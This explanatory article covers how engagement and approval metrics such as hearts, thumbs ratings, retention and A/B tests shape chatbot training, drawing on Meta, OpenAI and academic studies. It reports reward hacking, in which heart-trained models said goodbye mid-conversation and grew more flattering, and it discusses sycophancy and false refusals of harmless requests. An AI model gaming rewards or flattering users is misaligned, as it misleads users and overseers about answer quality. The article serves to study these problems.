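# How engagement and approval metrics enter chatbot training

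## How a chatbot is trained and where usage data can enter

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI is a product built around a large language model, a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time. The companies that run these products record how people use them. Some of these records are engagement metrics, which count use, such as messages sent, the length of conversations, and the days on which someone came back. Others are approval metrics, which count expressions of liking, such as a thumbs-up or a vote for one answer over another. Both can shape how the chatbot talks, in ways that depend on the stage of development at which the company uses them.

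### From predicting text to answering questions

The first stage is pre-training. The developer runs a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next word better. The resulting base model continues text and does little else reliably. If someone gives it the text "I've written a plan for a café that opens only at night. Is it any good?", it may well continue in the same person's voice, adding that this is a first business and that all advice is welcome, because text like this often opens a forum post on the web. It may also produce an answer, or several written as if by different strangers.

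Post-training, which is everything after that, turns the text predictor into an assistant with a particular manner. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts paired with good answers, written by people or by other models, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The model now replies to the café question, in the tone of the examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, gives a figure of roughly 10,000 examples at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT. For Tülu 3, a later and fully open recipe, it gives about a million.

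Each example shows the model one acceptable reply, but there are hundreds of acceptable replies about the café, and people like some of them much more than others. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often do the scoring by checking the result. Such checkable rewards are now used in much of post-training. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained on them at length before a final stage that also included scores for general preference. A program can't check a café plan against a correct answer, so the score for prompts like it has to come from somebody's opinion. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers several things when it sets its reward signals, including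 correctness, safety and whether users like the answers.

### Fitting a reward model to choices

People cannot rate every answer a model writes during reinforcement learning, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgments. The training data usually come from raters who see one prompt with two answers and pick one. For example, answer A might call the night café a wonderful idea and add two gentle suggestions, while answer B points out that the plan leaves out wages and would lose money.

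The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the choice:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The reward model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%.

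To fit the scores, the developer alters a language model to output a single number and penalizes it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. If the rater picked B, the correction raises B's score relative to A's. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores move towards values that reproduce the raters' habits.

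The reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to both scores changes no prediction, so a high score means "better than the alternatives for this prompt" and is not an absolute grade. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, since both may be wrong. The data also record which answer won but not why. If raters picked A because encouragement is pleasant to read, the reward model will learn to score encouragement higher. The same happens with length and formatting. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team filtered its pairs by differences in length and emoji count to keep the reward model from learning those instead of quality.

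### The penalty for drifting

With a reward model in hand, the developer could simply push its score as high as it will go. That tends to end badly, because the reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble those it was fitted on. Lambert lists the typical wreckage: repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty, and training maximizes

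average reward - β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

The result depends heavily on the penalty weight β. In the exact solution, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the total is one. Suppose the café question had only answers A and B, equally likely at the start, and A's reward r was one point higher. At β = 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, the same share as the raters who preferred it. At β = 0.5, it gives A 88% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives A more than 99.99% of the time, so the quarter of raters who wanted the bad news about wages have almost no influence on what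 users receive. Real training stops short of the exact solution, but it can still turn a moderate preference among raters into a near-universal habit in the model.

The penalty is also the same for a shift towards flattery as for an equally large shift towards accuracy. It does give some protection against reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose, but that protection is partial. The twelfth version of Meta's characters beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on prompts from user traffic, whereas successful versions had typically scored between 50% and 65%. When Meta tried it on real users, use per active user was 2.9% lower. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

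### Paid annotators and users are different judges

Traditionally, the choices used to train a reward model come from paid annotators. A lab contracts a data company, agrees on detailed instructions, and receives labelled comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 small. Users are another source of choices, and there are good reasons to expect them to disagree with annotators.

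An annotator reads a stranger's question about a café and applies guidelines. The user is asking about their own plan, may be hoping for reassurance, and hasn't agreed to follow any guidelines. Researchers have long asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, a question Lambert credits to John Schulman. The risk is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A lab can have one annotator write a prompt and another judge the answers, but users always judge answers to their own prompts.

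Most of what users supply is behaviour, which has to be interpreted. Meta logged whether a person wrote again within ten minutes of an answer. Someone who did not may have been bored, satisfied or interrupted. Nie and colleagues found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they used annotators' preferences as the main reward and users' behaviour as a secondary one.

Annotators are not neutral judges, and they often disagree with one another. When the Meta team tested a trained reward model against the choice of one randomly picked annotator, the model matched that choice 60.2% of the time, barely better than the 59.0% of an untrained one. On pairs where three annotators had all agreed, the figures were 71.0% and 66.8%. Meta had also asked its annotators to rank answers by how *engaging* they were. A company can therefore pursue engagement through paid judges who never use the product,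 so it matters both who judged the answers and what instructions they were given.

### Checkpoints, system prompts and A/B tests

A single development cycle produces several checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from different training stages, data mixtures or reward settings. The company could release any of them, so someone has to choose one.

The company can also change behaviour without any training by editing the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation. Adding a line that asks for frank criticism would change the answer about the café that same day. On a Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI used the system prompt to make a model less flattering while it prepared to withdraw that model. Lambert reports that fine-tuning a personality into a model, which changes its weights, holds up better than prompting for one.

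Companies choose between versions of a product by running A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions and compare their behaviour. The control group keeps the existing version, the other group gets the new one, and each person stays in the same group for the whole test. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, show why random assignment matters with the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where customers who saw more crashes were less likely to cancel. This was because heavy users see more crashes and also cancel less, not because crashes made customers stay. Random assignment makes the comparison fair by spreading heavy users evenly across both groups.

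The result usually takes the form of a lift, the percentage by which the new version's average exceeds the control's:

lift = 100 × (test average / control average - 1)

If control users open the chatbot on an average of 2.0 days a week and test users on 2.1, the lift is 5%. Some of that may be luck, so analysts add a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would contain the true lift in 95% of repetitions of the experiment. An interval from 1% to 9% is decent evidence of a real increase. With an interval from -2% to 12%, the new version may have had no effect or even reduced use. Meta typically gave each version 10% of traffic and read the results after one week.

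Even a well-run experiment shows only how a change affects the chosen metric. Kohavi and Longbotham warn that a search engine can raise its number of queries by getting worse, since people must search again to find what they wanted. Chatbots add another difficulty because users change what they ask in response to the answers they get. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) constructs a case with two models that draft emails. The better model matches or beats the other on both easy and hard requests. Its excellent first drafts encourage people to bring it harder problems, which it fails more often than easy ones, so its success rate over two rounds is 81.1%, compared with 86.7% for the weaker model. An A/B test on success rate would pick the weaker model, although a test on a fixed set of prompts could pick the better one.

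### Training routes and selection routes

A metric can affect a chatbot in two ways. On the training route, it changes the model's weights, through a reward or through the choice of training data. On the selection route, developers use it to choose which finished version, prompt or feature users receive, without changing any candidate's weights.

Usage data can enter through the choice of training data. In rejection sampling, a developer has a model write several answers to a prompt, scores them, and uses the best one as a fine-tuning example if it clears a threshold. Meta's team built predictors for five user reactions, including a heart, but in the end picked examples using two, the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user would write again.

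| Metric | Stage it enters | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and emoji reactions | Reward during reinforcement learning | The weights |
| Predicted chance that the user writes again | Choice of fine-tuning examples | The weights |
| A user's pick between two answers in the app | Reward-model data, or a comparison of versions | The weights, or which version ships |
| Messages sent, days active, retention (the share of users still active after a set period) | A/B test | Which checkpoint, system prompt or feature users get |
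| Votes on Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous models | Leaderboard ranking | Which version a company enters and releases |

Reinforcement learning scores every answer the model writes in training, so even a slight bias in the score has many chances to influence the model. However, the standard method treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode. Outcomes that take weeks to appear, such as whether a user's café failed, don't affect the reward unless someone builds a predictor for them. An A/B test can measure a week of real behaviour directly, but it produces only one result at a time and can compare only the candidates that training happened to produce.

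These routes affect each other. The version that wins an A/B test is released, and users' conversations with it supply prompts for the next round of training. Meta trained from the same checkpoint on prompts from its latest model's traffic and on prompts from older versions, and training on the recent prompts raised use per active user by 10.6%. Outsiders can rarely trace such a loop at other companies. Lambert writes that, as of mid-2026, the training of chatbot personalities is largely unexplored in the public literature, including how companies adjust them to maximize engagement.

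## What engagement, approval and satisfaction metrics measure

Most metrics that companies use for chatbots are simple fractions, and even when two have similar names, one can rise while the other falls. Definitions vary a little between companies, but these are typical.

| Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up rate | Answers that got a thumbs-up ÷ all answers shown |
| Side-by-side win rate | Comparisons in which the judge picked this version's answer ÷ all comparisons |
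| Continuation probability | Answers after which the user wrote again within a set time ÷ all answers |
| Mean conversation length | Messages ÷ conversations |
| Daily return rate | Yesterday's users who came back today ÷ all of yesterday's users |
| 30-day retention | Members of a starting group still active 30 days later ÷ the whole starting group |
| Satisfaction score | Average reply to a survey question about a session |

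An approval rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated from all answers or only the rated ones. Suppose users see 1,000 answers, give 20 a thumbs-up and five a thumbs-down, and leave the rest unrated. Only 2% of all answers got a thumbs-up, but 80% of the ratings are positive. Neither figure measures what users thought of the other 975 answers.

In a side-by-side comparison, annotators judge every pair of replies. In Meta's version, they chat with a character and choose between two models' replies at each turn. The conversation continues from one of the replies, picked at random, so that the history favours neither model. This method compares single replies fairly, but it is poor at showing which model performs better over a whole conversation.

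Average conversation length depends on continuation probability. If the chance that the user sends another message is c after every answer, the average conversation contains 1/(1 - c) answers, so a small increase in c, from 0.9 to 0.95, doubles the average from 10 answers to 20. Chai Research, a companion chatbot company, used mean conversation length as a proxy for engagement and reported retention separately in Irvine, Boubert and colleagues' *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023).

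Users who have longer sessions with a chatbot don't necessarily return more often. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examines logs from Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the most sessions had shorter ones on average, and the 10% with the longest sessions came back less often. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that cutting conversations short would bring people back. But a company still has to decide whether "engaging" means long sessions or frequent returns.

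### Breadth and depth

Meta's A/B tests use two metrics that separate how often people come from how much they do. Nie and colleagues call them engagement breadth and engagement depth. For n users over a test window:

breadth = (1/n) × sum over all users of (days active / days in the window)

depth = total usage / number of users with any usage

The team defines usage only as an aggregate measure of engagement, so this example counts messages sent. Over seven days, Ana uses the chatbot every day and sends 70 messages, Ben uses it on two days and sends 20, and Chloe never opens it.

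breadth = (7/7 + 2/7 + 0/7) / 3 = 0.43

depth = (70 + 20) / 2 = 45 messages

Chloe lowers breadth but has no effect on depth. Suppose a new version leads Ben to stop using the chatbot and changes nothing for the others. Breadth falls to 0.33, but depth rises 56% to 70, even though the group sends fewer messages in total. If Ben instead stays and Chloe tries the chatbot on one day, sending three messages, breadth rises to 0.48 and depth falls to 31.

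Departures like Ben's can also make depth misleading in an A/B test. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but depth compares only the people who were active, and the new version may have changed who was active. A rise in depth is much easier to trust when breadth also rises, as it did in most of Meta's tests.

### Four hard cases

Someone planning a night café asks whether it needs a special licence, gets a clear yes with the name of the form, and closes the app. The answer scores badly on conversation length and on whether she continued the conversation. She may not leave a rating either. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumbs-up on early clarifying questions and save it for the final, concrete answer. Models trained to predict these ratings therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of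 a conversation, where flattery is common. The chatbot would score well on retention if she came back with another question, but someone who needs one licence may have no reason to.

Another user opens the app forty times a day and wishes he didn't. He has a perfect return rate and long conversations, and he may well like the answers, so only a survey that asked about regret would distinguish him from a satisfied user.

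User reactions are a poor guide to whether a refusal was justified. A user who is refused help reading a partner's private messages is likely to press thumbs-down, leave, or prefer a rival model that complies, and so is a user whose harmless question is wrongly declined. Telling the two cases apart requires judging the request itself. Meta used a language model to do this, and tracked false refusals (refusals of harmless requests) separately from engagement. The false refusal rate on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5% across the fifteen versions of its chatbot.

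Suppose the chatbot had told the café owner that she needed no licence, and she had given the answer a thumbs-up. In spring, an inspector closes the café because it has no licence. The thumbs-up stays in the log as evidence of a good answer. If she cancels her subscription, retention falls, but nothing in the data connects the cancellation to the answer that caused it months earlier.

### When behaviour does not reveal preferences

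More detailed logs might help with some of these cases, but the case of the user who can't stop is harder. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this user to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want, will conclude that the guest wants more and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl might have been right if it had held salad.

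To see what follows when that assumption fails, Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as two decision-makers. One is impulsive and reacts to whatever is in front of it. The other is reflective, and its judgment defines what is good for the person. The person works through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and four numbers matter:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective side is still interested.
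- W is the value of doing something else instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side wants another.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulsive side, so that the person carries on without thinking. The paper calls this "moreishness".

The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 - q) items on average and gains v - W from each. After that, impulse keeps the person there for another p/(1 - p) items, each of which costs W in lost time. Adding the two phases gives

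expected benefit = (v - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p)

expected length = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the person stays away altogether. With W set to 1, some invented values show the trouble:

| Content | v | q | p | Length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 2 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
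| Delivers its value more slowly | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

All three changes double the length of a visit, but one doubles the benefit, one reduces it to zero and one cuts it by 40%. A platform that records only length can't tell them apart. If p rose any further in the harder-to-put-down version, the benefit would turn negative and the person would quit, so the length would drop from 10 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximizes length leaves the user with no benefit. Until moreishness reaches that setting, each increase would look like an improvement in an A/B test on session length.

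The slow version involves no compulsion. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video. A chatbot that gives a recipe one step per message would have the same effect.

The platform in the model goes wrong even though it is trying to make its users happy, because it infers their happiness from how much they use it. However, Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing the benefit to users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

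It is uncertain how far this applies to chatbots. The model assumes a feed of statistically similar items and a person whose habits never change, whereas chatbot users steer the conversation with every message. It also assumes that people decide reflectively whether to visit and act on impulse only once they arrive, so Kleinberg and colleagues recommend tracking how many people visit as well as how long they stay. Long sessions combined with falling visitor numbers, as in Ben's case, suggest that impulse is keeping people there. But if people also open the app on impulse, return visits are no more reliable a guide than session length.

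### Liking, wanting and benefit

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) directly compared what people engage with and what they say they want. They recruited 806 users of Twitter, now X, and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the person whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

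Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, and they rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. Yet Twitter's own randomized experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The researchers had expected the ranking to leave readers happier and less angry. They reasoned that platforms test their rankings for retention and that people return to what makes them feel good. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

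When the researchers re-sorted the same tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same, so asking people what they want has its own biases. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to re-sort and asked about them immediately, so the study doesn't show what users would have endorsed a month later.

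Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each participant got one of five versions of the model, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had life experiences. The team varied the model's warmth by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity at different strengths.

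After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because participants liked the cold versions more than they had at first. Throughout the month, they found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones. Side-by-side votes and thumbs ratings mostly record first impressions. A company that chose between these versions on first impressions would overestimate how much its users will enjoy the warmth later.

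The results for wanting were different. Each week, the team asked participants how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it grew faster. People who had used a warm version also scored 5.8 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. But there was no detectable difference in their emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.05) or social health.

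For 23.0% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used the warm versions instead of the cold ones, one more showed this pattern. This is not a rate of addiction, because "wanting" here means reported sadness, and much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The experiment also fixed how often people talked to the model, so it couldn't measure whether they would have returned by choice. Its one behavioural test gave a weaker result. Although 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average.

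*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a two-wave study of Character.AI users, finds that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicts lower well-being, through less interaction with other humans. The participants had chosen to use the chatbot themselves, so other differences between them may explain part of the link.

### The case for "healthy engagement"

OpenAI rejects time spent as a measure and prefers return visits. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that the company calls its aim "healthy engagement". OpenAI spokesperson Hannah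 Wong told them that returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

Return visits are in several ways a better metric than conversation length. The café owner who got her answer and left counts as a failure if the metric is conversation length, but may count as a success if it is whether she returns. Padding an answer can lengthen a conversation, but it also gives people a reason to try a competitor. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right that people's reflective side usually decides whether to visit, returning is a more considered choice than sending one more message.

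People also return to chatbots for reasons other than usefulness. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions were no more helpful than the cold ones, but they still left people wanting more AI companionship. If some of that desire leads to more visits, a company could raise its return rate without making the product more useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, with 981 participants, in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but either way, frequent use doesn't prove that a user is doing well.

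A company needs evidence beyond engagement itself to show that its engagement is healthy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A compulsive visit would raise that number as much as a useful one. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample of users to see whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. They also suggest looking at break reminders, which should have little effect on someone who is still interested but should prompt someone who is there on impulse to stop. OpenAI began showing such reminders during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. The share of users who stop when they see one would roughly measure how many had already stayed longer than they wanted.

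## Thumbs and heart reactions as a training reward

Meta has published the most detailed account of a company training a chatbot on its own users' ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI assistant to earn more heart reactions and then tested them on live traffic. They argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not want what ordinary users want. They use the heart as a stand-in for users' satisfaction, without claiming the two are the same.

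### Why Meta chose the heart

Meta AI users can press and hold an answer to add a heart. The team wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, they compared how people rated answers on their first day with whether those people were active between days 8 and 14.

A logistic regression estimated how the odds of retention changed with each type of reaction while other factors stayed fixed, including how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they generated images. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down.

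These effects are modest. If 30% of users normally stay, raising their odds of staying by 8% (from 0.43 to 0.46) increases that share to 31.6%. The regression also can't show that hearts cause users to stay. Someone who already enjoys talking to chatbots will probably both leave hearts and come back, and a chatbot that gets more hearts from everyone else might not retain any more of them. Han and colleagues could have checked this in their live test, but they report no retention figures for it.

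### Turning rare hearts into a score

Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get a heart, so on a random sample, a classifier could be right about 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". The team therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 100,000 answers had hearts. Each example included up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and a label of 1 (heart) or 0 (no heart). The team trained a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, on this set to predict the probability of a heart.

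Standard reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, but heart reactions apply to single answers. One user hearts a birthday poem and another leaves a tax answer unmarked, so the classifier can do well partly by learning which topics and moods attract hearts. To see how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired preferences from Anthropic, removed one answer from each pair, and trained a classifier on the rest. It was only 3% less accurate at picking preferred answers than a model trained on the full pairs. This suggests that the fitting method can work without pairs, but the labels in that experiment still came from comparisons. A missing heart is much weaker evidence, since the answer may have been bad, or it may have been fine and the user just didn't react.

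On 5,000 later conversations, the heart predictor reached an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it would score an answer with a heart above one without 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the team considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

The heart-based reward also penalized valid refusals, because people rarely heart a response that refuses their request. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally, so the team left the data largely unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the penalty.

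### Three versions on live traffic

Han and colleagues trained a larger Llama 3 model with three rewards. The helpfulness reward came from annotators' choices, the safety reward from their labels of unsafe answers, and the third from the heart predictor. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model wrote four answers at a time, and training favoured the best-scoring one. A KL penalty limited how much the model could change. They trained three versions, which differed only in the weight on the heart reward.

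| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness weight | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Safety weight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Heart weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

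In the live test, the team randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The 28% lift was on a base rate of 0.1%, so it amounted to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts, on top of the usual 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from 187 to 374 extra hearts. The moderate version gained 97 hearts per million, with an interval from 7 to 187.

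Those intervals are probably too narrow. Han and colleagues treated each prompt as independent, but they had randomized users, and a single user can leave many hearts. A wider interval for the 28% result would still exclude zero, but one for the 9.7% result might not, since its current interval already comes close to zero.

The paper reports that helpfulness fell by about 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Only the differences between reward scores are meaningful, so win rates from the Bradley-Terry formula give a better sense of scale than these percentages. The baseline scored 0.25 points above the aggressive version, which implies that its answers would win about 56% of comparisons, and 0.07 points above the moderate version, which implies about 52%. The aggressive version was therefore noticeably worse by the annotators' standards, though far from useless.

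Han and colleagues describe safety as maintained, which slightly overstates the result, since both heart-trained versions broke safety rules more often than the baseline on the test prompts. The moderate version also refused fewer harmless requests, as one would expect from a reward that generally gives refusals lower scores.

The most visible change was in tone: the answers became bubblier, with more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. Their length hardly changed. In one of the paper's examples, a user expresses gratitude and the baseline wishes them a wonderful rest of the day, while the higher-scoring reply wishes them a blessed day filled with joy, love and positivity. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the change would have done little for someone with a practical question, such as how to get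 a café licence.

### Why "bye" earned hearts

Both heart-trained versions also began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. In one example, a user greets the chatbot and the moderate version replies that it was nice chatting. In another, a user types gibberish several times and the aggressive version replies with a new goodbye each time.

Users typically leave a heart at the end of a conversation, when they have what they came for and the chatbot is saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The classifier learned this association, but nothing in its data showed that users were already content before the goodbye. Reinforcement learning then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, as if goodbyes caused the contentment, which is a plain case of reward hacking.

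The hack accounts for little of the gain in hearts, though training can reinforce a behavior even when it adds little reward. The share of answers containing "bye" rose by 2.08 percentage points between the baseline and the aggressive version, or 20,800 answers per million. Even if these answers were still twice as likely to get a heart, they would add only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. The warmer tone probably accounts for most of the rest.

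Han and colleagues list the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking because it didn't repeat farewells over and over. But its use of "bye" had almost tripled, and like the aggressive version, it asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A team that looked only for repeated farewells would have missed the change.

This hack also ended conversations. A company rewarding conversation length would have trained against it and wanted more of the follow-up questions that the heart reward discouraged. Training for approval and training for engagement can therefore have opposite effects on a chatbot's behavior. Han and colleagues mention a possible effect on long-term engagement but don't measure it.

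To limit the problem, the researchers tried several weights and avoided the highest. They also suggest, but did not test, counting the heart reward only when an answer's helpfulness score is high. This should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but block one in the middle. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs ratings to its GPT-4o update of April 2025, while the team behind Meta's AI characters later decided against optimizing user signals directly.

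### Screening releases with the same predictor

A heart predictor can influence a chatbot even if nobody trains on it. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of their model answer the same 10,000 prompts, then averaged the predicted chance of a heart for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version had produced in its A/B test, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

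A company can screen releases with a model that predicts heart reactions. Before any user sees a new checkpoint, the company scores its responses to a fixed set of prompts and holds it back if the average score falls. This is faster than a live test and avoids exposing users to bad versions. But it also makes predicted hearts a criterion for release, so a checkpoint that sounds less warm could be held back even if its answers were more accurate.

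Ten versions is a small sample, but the correlation is still strong across its 95% interval, which a standard calculation puts at roughly 0.80 to 0.99. A bigger reservation is that none of the ten had been trained directly to earn hearts. Training a model against a predictor can raise its predicted score without making users give more hearts. As a rough check, the predictor put the versions in the three-arm test in the right order but overestimated both gains. The average predicted score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, compared with live gains of 9.7% and 28%.

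Han and colleagues recommend using the screen only alongside checks for helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because relying on it alone would give too much weight to a positive tone. They also warn that retention, or whether users come back, is much harder to predict from a model's answers than an immediate reaction is. In practice, this biases what companies can screen for toward immediate reactions.

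### Who gives ratings, and when

Hearts are unusually rare, but other voluntary ratings are scarce too. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers attributed this to a lack of motivation, because rating an answer interrupts the work and doesn't benefit the person rating it.

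People did express opinions in their next prompt. A language model found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%, and its labels matched human readers' in 75% of a checked sample. Developers have more reason to complain than to praise, because a complaint may get them a better answer and praise usually won't. Conversations with negative sentiment were also the longest, at about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Measuring engagement by conversation length would therefore have made these frustrated developers look the most engaged.

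Thumbs ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, lean the other way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 563,612 rated interactions, and 79.8% of the ratings were positive. It would be a mistake to conclude that 80% of Claude's users were satisfied. The positive share of the ratings depends on three unknown numbers:

positive share = q × a / (q × a + (1 - q) × b)

Here q is the share of all interactions that satisfied the user, a is the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and b is the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Very different situations produce the same 80%:

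| Truly satisfied (q) | Who rates more | Positive share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Satisfied users, 4 times as often | 80% |
| 80% | Both equally often | 80% |
| 95% | Dissatisfied users, 4.75 times as often | 80% |

More ratings of the same kind would not show which row is true, because whether a rating exists depends on what it is supposed to measure. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites one deployed system where 34% of the ratings were positive but the estimated quality after correction was 83%.

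They also simulated the problem on a public dataset, using GPT-4's grades as the ground truth and making dissatisfied users more likely to respond. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A correction that used rough knowledge of how often people rate, and how much more often they complain than praise, reduced the error to 4 to 13 points. Without that knowledge, the more elaborate statistical models were still off by 22 to 33 points. The correction depends on knowing the direction of the bias, so assuming that unhappy users rate more would increase the error for a product where happy users do.

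An inaccurate average rating mostly affects dashboards, while training is affected more by which conversations people rate. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings for Meta's characters differed considerably between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings from the type of conversation without evaluating the answer. The team's reward models also relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns, so if a user was already delighted, the next answer scored well regardless of its content.

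The mix of rated conversations also changes over time. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated Claude conversations about software development fell, while the share about more personal topics rose. Sharma and colleagues suggest that programmers may have had fewer basic failures to report because the models had improved. If so, making a model better at coding would leave the company with a smaller share of ratings on coding and a larger share on relationships and mental health, where a pleasing answer is harder to tell from a good one.

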